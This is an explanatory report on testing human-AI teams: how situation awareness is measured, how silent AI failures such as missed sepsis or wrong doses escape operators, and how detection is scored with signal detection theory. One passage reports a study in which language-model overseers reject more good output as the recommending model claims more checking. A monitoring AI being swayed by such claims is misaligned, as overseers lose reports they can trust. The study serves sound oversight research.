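# Testing Human-AI Teams in Realistic Operations: Situation Awareness and the Detection of AI Failures

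## What a test of a human-AI team has to find out

Testing a human-AI team means measuring how well a person and an AI system do a job together, and how reliably the person catches the system's mistakes. The methods come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in this field spent decades studying autopilots, alarms and process control before machine learning became common. They now use the same methods to test AI systems that score patients, search images for targets, steer cars and write software, where a person is still responsible for the result.

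A nurse on a night shift might have twelve patients and a dashboard that shows an AI model's risk score for each. At 3 a.m. the dashboard marks the man in bed 7 as low risk. His breathing has quickened since midnight, his blood pressure has dropped a little and he has become slightly confused. He is in the early stages of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the model has missed it and the nurse gets no alarm or error message.

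To judge whether this ward is safe, testers have to find out whether the nurse understands what is happening to the patient, whether she makes the right decision with the dashboard in front of her (here, to call a doctor), and whether she notices that the score is wrong.

The nurse may do well on one of these questions and badly on another. She may notice that the man is getting worse but not call the doctor on duty, because the score is low and the doctor is busy. She may call because his daughter insists, which helps him but leaves the faulty score undiscovered for the next patient. Or she may distrust the score because it was wrong last week, and report it as wrong without knowing what is the matter with the man. A tester who records only whether she called would count the daughter's intervention as a success for the team, and could not distinguish a nurse who noticed the decline but deferred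 from one who didn't notice it.

### What the operator sees, checks and decides

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system, judged by their joint output. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, adds that the task must require the two to collaborate and coordinate. The report focuses on the military, but the committee meant many of its conclusions to apply to civilian work too. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" misleads users about what the software can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that leave the person plainly in charge. The committee kept the word because team members depend on each other, but denied that it makes person and machine equals in authority or responsibility. The dispute matters little for testing, because a dashboard that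 changes what a nurse does has to be tested together with the nurse, whatever the pair is called.

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The nurse perceives that the man's breathing rate has risen from 16 to 24 breaths a minute, understands from this and his blood pressure that he may have sepsis, and foresees that he could need intensive care before morning. A person can fail at any level, and the remedy depends on which. Larger numbers on the screen help a nurse who overlooked the breathing rate, but not one who saw it and missed its meaning. The AI is also part of the situation. If its score is based on measurements that a colleague entered at midnight, a nurse who knows this has good reason to discount it. Researchers measure such knowledge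 by asking people questions, either while a simulation is paused or while the work continues.

Joint performance is how well the person and the AI do together, compared with each alone. If a nurse alone would spot seven of ten deteriorating patients and the model alone would spot eight, a team that spots nine has gained from the pairing. A team that spots only seven has gained nothing from the model. The National Academies consider a team effective if it does better than either member alone. Many buyers would accept a team that does better than the unaided person, a lower standard that is perhaps fair where nobody would let the AI work alone.

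Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A nurse who opened the chart behind every score in her first month and opens none in her sixth has become complacent if the model is still wrong about one patient in fifty. This definition requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article that develops a questionnaire on the subject, describes complacency as monitoring below a normative rate. It also notes that researchers have often measured complacency simply as a missed or late detection. That measure can mislead, because an operator can miss an error without being complacent. Someone who checks one output in a hundred from a system that errs once in a million may be using her time well, even if she misses the one error.

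Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, in a discussion of algorithmic advice in hiring. The definition covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a nurse gives a drug because the system recommends it, even though the patient's chart lists an allergy. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system missed it. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgment in nursing, describes a novice who puts off reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything".

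Authors define complacency and automation bias differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. By their definition, the nurse who overlooks the man in bed 7 is complacent, whereas by Mosier's she has made an omission error through automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) offers a single model for both. The inconsistency is less of a problem if "complacency" refers to how much a person checks, which a log of opened charts can show, and "automation bias" refers to what she relies on when she decides.

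An operator is out of the loop when she no longer follows the process closely enough to step in well. For example, if a hazard appears after a car has steered itself for an hour, the driver first has to work out his lane, his speed and what the car is about to do. People in this state are slower to detect and understand problems. The National Academies list poor feedback from the system, low engagement, lapses of vigilance and misplaced trust as causes, so an operator can fall out of the loop without being careless.

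Some work happens too fast for anyone to follow. For cyber defense, for example, the committee describes "on-the-loop" control, in which the operator switches the automation off or changes its behavior after an error and is not expected to prevent the error. Scoring her on every error she failed to prevent would not measure how well she does her job.

### How AI failures stay hidden

For testing purposes, an AI failure is any wrong, missing or out-of-scope output or action that the operator should catch. Failures can be hard to notice for very different reasons.

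A nurse can check a wrong alert because it appears on the screen. When the system misses a sick patient, though, the display looks the same as it does for a healthy one, so she can find the miss only by examining patients whom the system gives her no reason to examine.

A false alarm is easy to notice once, and the damage comes by accumulation. In another scene from *Deciding with the machine*, a ward nurse gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients whom she finds stable, after weeks of similar ones, and dismisses it by reflex. Clinicians call this alert fatigue, and its price falls due when an alert is true. (The operator's own false-alarm rate is a separate quantity: the share of correct AI outputs that she wrongly rejects or flags.)

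Plausible wrong answers matter more now that people use language models. A discharge summary in good clinical prose may give last year's dose of a blood thinner, and a reader would catch the error only by checking the record. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes readers less inclined to put effort into working out an alternative, and so more likely to accept it uncritically.

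Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the relation between a system's inputs and the correct outputs changes. The National Academies give the example of a military system that looks for targets in a new region with a model trained on images from an old one. On the ward, the cause might be a new laboratory analyzer whose readings run slightly higher. No single output reveals the change, so a nurse who rightly trusted the scores in January has no clear reason to stop trusting them in June.

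A test also has to find out what happens when the system works outside its scope. The committee calls a system brittle when it fails, often unexpectedly, at the limits of what its designers built it for, and mentions a Tesla that mistook the moon for a stoplight. People can also provoke such failures on purpose; a small piece of tape on a road sign led another Tesla to go 85 miles an hour instead of 35. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a system may confidently predict a low risk of cancer even in unfamiliar cases, and that a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

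The distinction between announced and silent failures applies to all of these. A silent failure produces no alarm, error message or failed check. The same fault can take either form, as these invented examples from the ward show.

| Failure | Silent form | Announced form |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Low score for a patient with sepsis | Score grayed out because the blood pressure is six hours old |
| False alarm | Alert for a stable patient | Alert with a notice that a sensor has come loose |
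| Plausible wrong answer | Summary with an outdated dose | Summary with a mark beside a dose that has no match in the record |
| Drift | Scores that worsen over months | Monthly audit that reports falling accuracy |
| Work outside scope | Adult model scores a child as usual | Model refuses because the patient is under 18 |

Designers can make a system announce a fault that would otherwise be silent, but only if they foresaw it. Silent failures are also hard to study because nothing in the ordinary records points to them. Experimenters therefore often insert wrong outputs on purpose, so that they know the right response in advance.

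### Why separate tests do not predict the team

A tester cannot work out how well the nurse and the model will do together from their separate scores on the same old cases, although getting those scores would be much cheaper. Suppose that the model sorts 1,000 patients into urgent and not urgent and gets 900 right, and that the nurse gets 800 right without the model. If the nurse's 200 errors include all 100 of the model's, both are wrong on those 100 patients, and no way of choosing between their answers can get more than 900 right. If their errors never coincide, always choosing the right answer when they disagree would get all 1,000 right, but their separate scores would still be 900 and 800.

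The nurse also behaves differently with a dashboard than without one. Suppose she catches 20 of the model's 100 wrong outputs and wrongly overrules 30 of its 900 right ones. The team gets 890 patients right, compared with 800 for the nurse alone and 900 for the model alone. If she had caught 60 wrong outputs, the team would have got 930 right with the same model. Now suppose the model drifts until it is wrong about 250 patients, while she still catches one in five wrong outputs and overrules one in thirty right ones. She corrects 50 errors and introduces 25, so the team gets 775 right, fewer than the 800 she would get right alone. The National Academies also acknowledge that a team may do objectively worse than its human members would without AI support.

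The nurse's rate of catching errors depends on the machine, so a tester can't measure it once and assume it will hold for other systems. Automation frees people for other tasks, which then draw their attention away from the automation. The National Academies also cite Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation is, and the more of the work it covers, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must take over. So a software update that makes a model more accurate could also lower the share of its remaining errors that the nurse catches, and a test of the model alone would show only the improvement.

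For the same reason, the committee holds that nobody can break a team's performance down into individual performances. It judges that a human-AI team will outperform both its human and AI members only if the people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. All of these depend on the people as well as the software. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that engineers who ran an experiment with nurses similarly call for testing the people and the algorithm at the same time, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

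### What the National Academies asked for

The National Academies committee traces uncertainty in testing to people and the environment, which testers have always known to vary, and to AI's blind spots, which are conditions under which the system is not robust. The US Department of Defense generally runs developmental tests early in a technology's life and operational tests as it matures. The committee found this sequence reasonable for deterministic software, which behaves the same way every time, but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI, partly because developers keep updating the code and a small change can have unexpected effects.

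Its research objectives begin with methods to evaluate teams "at or beyond the competence boundary" of the AI. An acceptance test that samples only routine cases would miss the conditions that justify having an operator. One common measure in those conditions is out-of-the-loop recovery time, roughly how long a person takes to get back in control. Testers need to know where the boundary lies, but the same chapter lists the discovery of blind spots and edge cases as an unsolved research problem. They can test beyond the limits they know about but have no sure way to reach the others, and the committee acknowledges that no known method guarantees complete coverage.

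The committee also wanted better testbeds, the facilities and software used for such trials. It wanted them to include enough real-world data to expose blind spots and drift, and to let researchers swap algorithms or datasets without rebuilding the whole testbed. The committee thought simulation suited basic research, but that a testbed with no real-world uncertainty would miss something critical.

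Finally, testing should continue after deployment. The committee called for evaluations with a person in the loop whenever the software changes meaningfully or the environment shifts. It also called for user tests before each update is released, especially when the update changes what the display shows or how the system behaves. These tests should examine how easily users can anticipate and detect unexpected behavior, and how easily technical staff can correct it. The committee noted that a "meaningful" change still had to be defined. This is a considerable gap because, depending on the definition, a hospital might retest its nurses with every monthly release or hardly ever. The chapter is a research agenda and sets no pass marks.

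### Control against realism

Researchers have tried to meet these demands with several kinds of study. In laboratory studies, volunteers supervise simplified control tasks. In others, professionals judge recorded cases with and without AI advice, or programmers and other reviewers check the work of language models and AI agents. Some studies put trained crews in full-scale simulators. Researchers also use field trials, military exercises and the records of systems in daily use.

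Tests differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they resemble the real work in task, people, equipment, pressure and frequency of failures. The frequency of failures causes the most trouble. To estimate how often operators catch a failure, an experimenter needs many failures and a known right answer for each, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory. On a real ward, failures may be rare, the right answer may emerge days later or never, and it would be unethical to hide a sepsis case from a nurse to test whether she finds it. But an experimenter who plants a failure in every tenth case effectively warns participants to stay alert, whereas a nurse on a real night shift gets no such warning.

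## Measuring situation awareness

Testers need special tools to find out what a nurse understood about a patient. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found 38 such tools and little evidence of how well most of them work. Depending on the tool, testers ask people factual questions about the situation, have them rate their own awareness, have an observer rate it, or infer it from signals such as gaze and brain activity.

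Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Department of Defense, caution against inferring situation awareness from performance instead of measuring it. In their account, given in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee one. An AI system in the team makes performance even weaker evidence of awareness, because an operator who accepts everything the AI proposes will perform perfectly as long as the AI is right, even if they know nothing about the situation.

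### Freeze probes

The best-studied tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988. The tester stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator factual questions about the situation at that moment. The tester then checks the answers against the simulator's record.

Testers do most of the work before the first run. They interview experienced operators and draw up a goal-directed task analysis, which lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. Green and colleagues give the example of an air traffic controller who has to keep aircraft from colliding. She needs to know where each aircraft is (perception), what course it is meant to fly and how the weather affects it (comprehension), and whether its course will cross another's (projection). The analysis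 limits the test to what the job requires, so a controller isn't asked to recall irrelevant details such as an airline's logo.

Testers then turn each need into a question. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, did this for a set of simulated flying tasks designed by NASA, in which volunteers' duties include keeping two fuel tanks at the right level. A perception question might be whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension question might be whether a tank is filling or emptying, which a volunteer can work out only by combining the states of several pumps. A projection question might be whether the tank will fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

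Operators should not be able to predict when a freeze will come or what the tester will ask, because otherwise they could memorize a few numbers and neglect the rest. Smith and colleagues waited 1.5 to 2.5 minutes before each freeze and drew 18 questions at random from a bank of 91.

Testers set a scoring tolerance for each numerical answer in advance. A sensible tolerance depends on how far off the operator could be before she would act differently.

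In an invented example, an operator supervises four drones searching a flooded valley for survivors. An AI system plans the drones' routes and marks possible people in the images. The simulation freezes after 11 minutes and 40 seconds.

| Level | Question | Simulator's record | Accepted answer | Operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which drones are over the east bank? | 2 and 4 | Exact | 2 and 4 | 1 |
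| Perception | How much charge does drone 3 have? | 41% | 36–46% | 55% | 0 |
| Comprehension | Which drone is behind its search plan? | 1 | Exact | 1 | 1 |
| Comprehension | Can drone 3 finish its strip and still get home? | No | Exact | Yes | 0 |
| Projection | When will drone 4 reach the power line? | In 3.5 minutes | 2.5–4.5 minutes | In 3 minutes | 1 |
| Projection | Which drone will have to turn back first? | 3 | Exact | 2 | 0 |

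The operator scores three out of six, with one correct answer at each level. The pattern of errors is more useful than the total, since all three could come from one wrong belief about a battery. A more prominent charge indicator might correct them all. If she had known the charge was 41% and still thought the drone could get home, she would need a different aid, such as a display of the charge required for the return flight.

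One operator's answers at one freeze provide little evidence. If 12 of 20 operators answer the battery question correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between 40% and 80%. Guessing also inflates scores on yes-or-no questions. Smith and colleagues' volunteers correctly answered an average of 4.87 out of 6 such questions at each level, or 81%. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, the volunteers knew the answer only about 62% of the time.

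### Questions about the AI

The National Academies committee says research on people's awareness of an AI system should cover the AI's status, assignments and goals, the progress of its tasks, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the task and its projected actions. Some of this used to be fixed, and operators could learn it in training. It becomes part of the changing situation when a person and the AI pass tasks back and forth during the work.

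The committee also expects mismatches between people's and AI systems' understanding of a situation, because the two use different sensors and interpret the information differently. A tester can look for these mismatches by recording both what the AI's display showed and what was true. Here are four more questions from the same invented freeze.

| Question | True answer | Shown on the AI's display | Operator's answer | Score |
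|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing with drone 2? | Repeating a strip because the images were blurred | The same | Repeating a strip | 1 |
| What part of the east bank have the cameras not seen? | The ground under the trees | None; the whole bank is shaded as searched | None | 0 |
| How sure is the AI that the shape by the barn is a person? | 35% | 35%, in a submenu | About 80% | 0 |
| What will the AI do with drone 1 next? | Send it to the north bank | The same | Send it to the north bank | 1 |

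The two wrong answers need different fixes. The operator overestimated the AI's confidence because she hadn't read the correct number, so moving it out of the submenu might help. Her answer about the unsearched ground repeated an error on the display. This is a silent failure, and watching the display more closely would only have made her more confident in the wrong answer. A tester who used the display as the answer key would also have marked her correct. She could have found the gap by looking at the camera images, or by knowing that the system counts ground as searched once a drone has flown over it.

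These questions can also change the behavior the tester wants to observe. An operator who was just asked what the cameras missed will probably look for gaps for the rest of the session. It seems safer to use separate runs, without such questions, to measure how often operators notice failures, or to hold those runs first.

### Real-time probes

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, measures situation awareness without freezing the task. The operator receives a signal when a question is waiting, accepts the question when her workload allows, and answers while the task continues and the displays stay on. Since she can look up most answers, the main score is the time she takes to answer correctly.

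Suppose two operators both correctly answer that drone 3 will have to turn back first. The first operator answers in two seconds. The second takes nine, during which she opens each drone's battery page in turn. The first operator either knew the answer or knew exactly where to find it, and she would get credit under SPAM in both cases. Under SAGAT, she would get credit only if she could answer from memory.

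Researchers disagree about which of these is the better idea of awareness. Critics of SAGAT object that it tests memory. An experienced nurse may not remember a breathing rate because she knows it is always in the top left corner of the screen, so testing her with the screen blank underrates her awareness. One reply is that people seldom reread everything before they act, so they decide from what they remember. That seems right for a driver with two seconds to react, but it is less convincing for a nurse who can take a minute to read the chart.

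The other common objection to freezes is that they interrupt the work, which may change how the operator works afterward by breaking her concentration or giving her a rest. Testers can check this by running some sessions without freezes and comparing the results. SPAM interrupts less, but it adds a task, and a question asked while the displays are on can act as a hint. An operator asked about drone 3's battery, for example, will look at it. Operators also accept the questions in quiet moments, so SPAM may miss the busy ones, when awareness is most likely to suffer.

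### What the scores predict

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM on their sensitivity, how well they predict performance and the objections to their methods. The National Academies report that she found 47 studies across various fields in which awareness predicted performance. Green and colleagues interpret her analysis and a second one as showing that both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well. Because Endsley developed SAGAT, support from others is useful. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice because it has the most evidence behind it, although the review also notes that the method is awkward to use.

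A sensitive measure detects a difference where there is one. Green and colleagues describe an early experiment by Endsley in which comprehension was worse when a task was fully automated than when it was partly automated or manual. A test that recorded only task results could easily have missed this difference.

The second analysis that Green and colleagues cite, by Bakdash (2021) and five colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, is much less encouraging about awareness in general. It covers 678 correlations between awareness and performance, drawn from 77 papers and ten measures. The average correlation was 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, and the researchers could not explain most of this spread. They conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully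 improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

Forty-seven supportive studies are compatible with a low average correlation, because a link can be real in many studies and still be weak. A weak link is also roughly what one would expect for a human-AI team in routine operation. If the AI flies the drones well, a confused operator gets the same result as an alert one until the AI makes a mistake. Awareness may still be useful, but because the correlation is low, a buyer shouldn't accept better SAGAT scores as proof of a safer system without also testing what operators do when the AI fails.

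### Why people overrate their own awareness

The cheapest method is to ask people how aware they were. The usual questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), has ten items in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers the operator's arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information and her familiarity with the situation. The score is

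SART = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

where each term is the sum of its items. With ten-point items, scores can range from −23 to 67.

Suppose the drone operator fills in the form after her shift. It felt calm, so she rates the three demand items 3, 4 and 3 (totalling 10). She felt alert, with capacity to spare, so she rates the supply items 7, 7, 6 and 6 (26). The displays seemed clear, so she rates the understanding items 8, 8 and 7 (23). Her score is 23 − (10 − 26) = 39, well into the upper half of the scale, although she was wrong about the battery charge and didn't know that part of the east bank was unsearched. She answered honestly, but she couldn't lower her ratings for the unsearched ground without knowing about it, and a silent failure gives her no reason to suspect a problem.

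The evidence fits this explanation. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some studies found a moderate correlation between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Self-ratings varied with people's confidence and workload instead. They can also depend on the outcome, since people whose mission went well tend to remember having understood it. Green and colleagues report that SART weakly predicts mission performance and that a similar questionnaire for infantry doesn't predict it at all.

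An experiment with autonomous vehicles shows how hard such scores are to interpret. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people at Cranfield University to monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They watched camera feeds, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard with the screens off, or used both the feeds and the vest. Each person completed 18 trials and filled in SART after every one.

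For the drone, the average score was 15.98 with the cameras alone and 21.52 with the vest alone, so people rated their awareness higher when they could see nothing. Of the 5.54-point difference, about 3.3 points come from lower demand, 0.3 from higher supply and only 2.0 from better understanding, according to the published averages for the three groups of items. The difference in understanding between the vest alone and the cameras alone, taken over both vehicles, was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore reflects a situation that felt simpler, as a simulation might well feel with the screens off. The vest may still have been the better display, because it pointed straight at the hazards.

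The formula can produce other odd results. With the cameras alone, participants reported more arousal and concentration for the drone than for the car, which added about 2.4 points to their awareness score for the drone, the harder task. Demand also correlated with scores on a standard workload questionnaire, at between 0.55 and 0.90 in the six conditions. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the three parts separately. Participants also stated the number, positions and order of the hazards in every trial. Checking these statements against the simulator would have shown how much they knew, but the paper reports only the ratings.

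Workload and awareness are related. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. A questionnaire that mostly measures workload may therefore give a roughly correct picture of awareness on average. It would still give the wrong result for a relaxed operator who has stopped checking, which is the main concern when people supervise a reliable AI system.

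### Observers and behavior

An observer can rate an operator during the work, so the rating doesn't depend on memory. One scale, the Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS), was made to rate platoon leaders in urban combat exercises. There is some evidence that its ratings agree with answers to factual questions and that they predict performance. Green and colleagues warn that testers using it elsewhere need a new task analysis and new items, and can't assume that the new version will work as well. Medicine has its own scales for anesthetists, surgeons and resuscitation teams.

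An observer sees only behavior, though, and has to guess what the operator understands. For example, an operator calmly watching a wrong map looks the same as one calmly watching a correct map.

Logs and eye trackers have a similar limit. Software can record when an operator opens a window or presses a brake pedal, and an eye tracker can record whether she looked at the battery indicator. A recorded glance is good evidence that she had the chance to perceive the charge, but it doesn't show that she understood what the number meant for the return flight. Testers also have to decide in advance which actions count as signs of awareness, and Green and colleagues found few established measures to choose from. If testers use the task's result as the sign, they can't test whether awareness improves results, because they have defined the two as the same thing.

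### Estimating awareness without asking

Several recent projects have tried to replace questions with a continuous estimate of situation awareness. If this worked, an AI system could slow down or explain more when the operator lost track of the situation.

Smith and colleagues ran the most careful of these attempts. Thirty-one people did the simulated flying tasks for 24 minutes while six kinds of sensor recorded their brain waves, blood flow in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation froze 12 times, and participants answered 18 questions at each freeze to produce the awareness scores. The researchers trained statistical models to predict these scores from the signals and tested the models on held-back data. Their measure, Q², is the share of the variation in new scores that a model predicts. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one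 that does no better than always guessing the average.

| Awareness score | One model with all signals | Separate models for six sensors, combined | Brain waves and eye movements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The researchers retrained the models on shuffled scores 50 times, and none did as well as the model trained on the real scores. The signals seem to contain some information about awareness, but Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful for real-time intervention.

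Even these modest figures may be too high for operators who were not in the training data. Every participant's data appeared in both the training and test portions, so the models could learn each person's physiological patterns. The researchers also averaged each score with those of the freezes before and after it. A test score can therefore be based on mostly the same freezes as a neighboring score in the training data, and shuffling would not reveal this overlap because it separates neighboring scores. Testing the models on people excluded from training would be stricter.

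*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a probability model that estimates, moment by moment, how likely a nuclear control room operator is to have adequate situation awareness. Five experts read 212 event reports from Chinese plants and rated 11 conditions in each, such as training, stress and the quality of the displays. The researchers built the model from these ratings, and it also uses skin conductance and pupil size. They tested it with 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, who handled a simulated leak in a steam generator for about 25 minutes.

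The model's estimate fell from 0.776 to 0.762 across four points in the scenario, while the SAGAT score fell from 0.791 to 0.778. Chen and colleagues regard the differences of around 2% between the two as strong agreement. But the SAGAT scores hardly changed, so a constant guess of 0.78, chosen with hindsight, would have come within 1.4% of them every time. Showing that the model can detect a loss of awareness would require a test in which some operators lost it. The paper also describes two pauses for SAGAT questions but lists scores for four points, and it doesn't make clear where the other two scores came from.

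The same team trained a neural network to predict operators' SART answers from the 11 conditions, with an average error of 13.8% for overall awareness. They suggest that the network could replace the questionnaire. Perhaps it could, but it would reproduce the questionnaire's faults, including high scores for people who don't know what they have missed.

*Real-Time Assessment of Bystander's Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid* (Chang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) estimates situation awareness from video. Students without medical training gave a mannequin a nasal spray for opioid overdose that a drone had delivered. Two experts watched 110 half-minute clips from 11 videos and rated the student's perception, comprehension and projection from 1 to 5. A neural network was then trained to predict these ratings from posture, gaze and the positions of people and drone. At best, the network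 can predict the rating an expert observer would have given. With only 11 videos, it's also hard to know how well it would work in a different room or emergency.

### When the work cannot stop

Military operational tests are meant to resemble combat. Nobody can freeze a live exercise with aircraft in the air, and blanking a nurse's screens on a real ward would be dangerous. According to Green and colleagues, testers who can't interrupt operations mostly use questionnaires. Green and colleagues consider questionnaires inadequate wherever awareness is a critical part of the system. A well-tested questionnaire may be enough if the system could affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it. If a system is meant to improve awareness, they want the requirements to state which level of awareness it should improve and how, and they want testers to compare it with the old system on an objective measure.

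Green and colleagues suggest two ways to fit factual questions into a live test. Some crews can fly a realistic mission in a simulator during the test period, while testers measure their situation awareness with SAGAT or SPAM. Testers can also hold a short side exercise, called an excursion, which lasts less than a day and may involve only some of the participants. Its mission is more restricted, so the testers know the true situation throughout and can pause to ask about it. Both methods lose some realism, but an excursion on the third day of a tiring exercise is still more realistic than a laboratory test.

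The third proposal from Green and colleagues uses questions that soldiers already have to answer. Commanders issue lists of the information they most need, called essential elements of information, and units report back on them. If a sensor operator has to report on 50 known items, testers can measure how many she reported, how many reports were correct and how long they took, all without interrupting her. The method works best when the testers place the targets themselves. It is harder to use in a free-running mock battle, where testers may not know what was true at each moment. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the method.

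Human-AI teams make it even harder to measure situation awareness from an operator's routine reports. If the AI system drafts the reports, a complete and accurate report shows what the AI detected, and the operator may have sent it without reading it. The same problem would arise on a hospital ward, where the shift handover could serve as a natural test of what a nurse knows. A tester could compare what the nurse tells her colleague about the patient in bed 7 with the chart, but she would have to say it in her own words, before opening a software-written summary.

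## Measuring failure detection and decision quality

Situation awareness predicts performance only weakly, so testers also have to count the AI failures people catch, measure how long people take to catch them, and judge the decisions that follow.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a language model drafts a hospital's discharge summaries and a pharmacist checks the doses. Testers give her 200 summaries and plant a wrong dose in 20 of them. She flags 12 of the summaries with planted errors and 9 of the others.

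| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 12 hits | 8 misses | 20 |
| Right summaries | 9 false alarms | 171 correct acceptances | 180 |

Her detection rate, also called the hit rate, is 12/20, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate is 9/180, or 5%.

The detection rate means little alone, because a reviewer who flags every summary scores 100% without telling the hospital which ones to correct. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because it barely distinguishes the pharmacist, who stopped 12 wrong doses, from a reviewer who accepts all 200 summaries without reading them. The pharmacist judges 91.5% of the summaries correctly, and the other reviewer judges 90% correctly.

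*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an overseer can keep catching nearly every failure while wrongly rejecting more good output. In the experiment, five language models each decided whether to accept another model's restaurant recommendations. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and a customer review on the screen always revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much checking the recommending model claimed to have done. The overseers caught between 99% and 100% of the bad recommendations regardless of these claims. But as the claims grew more detailed, one overseer went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. The overseers were language models, so the figures don't carry over to a pharmacist, but a test that counted only catches would also miss this kind of change in her decisions.

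### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers with different detection rates may differ in how well they recognize errors, or only in how readily they flag things. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

In this theory, every summary arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong doses arouse more on average, but a right dose can look odd and a wrong one ordinary, so the two groups overlap. The pharmacist flags any summary that makes her suspicious enough. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong summaries and for right ones. Her criterion, c, shows how far her threshold for flagging lies from the midpoint between those averages. Both are in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

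d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253 and 5% becomes −1.645. The pharmacist's d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90. Her c is −(0.253 − 1.645)/2, or about 0.70. A d′ of 0 would mean that she couldn't tell wrong summaries from right ones. A positive c means that she is reluctant to flag. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

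| Reviewer | Wrong summaries flagged | Right summaries flagged | d′ | c | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist | 12 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 91.5% |
| A less hesitant colleague | 16 of 20 | 26 of 180 | 1.90 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Someone who flags everything | 20 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 0 | – | 10% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 0 | – | 90% |

The colleague is no better than the pharmacist at telling wrong doses from correct ones. He catches four more wrong doses because he flags more doses overall, which also leads to 17 more false alarms. The hospital should prefer his threshold if missing one wrong dose is worse than raising about four false alarms, which seems likely for a blood thinner but perhaps not for a vitamin.

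The distinction affects what a manager should do about a problem. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to reject items rather than worse at seeing faults. Reminding reluctant inspectors of the consequences of missed faults might help, but it would do little if they could no longer see the faults.

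The formulas separate sensitivity from the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. Testers can't check this from yes-or-no answers, but they can from ratings, for example on a scale from 1 (surely right) to 6 (surely wrong). Each possible cutoff on the scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting these pairs traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who can always tell them apart. The pharmacist's d′ corresponds to an area of about 0.91.

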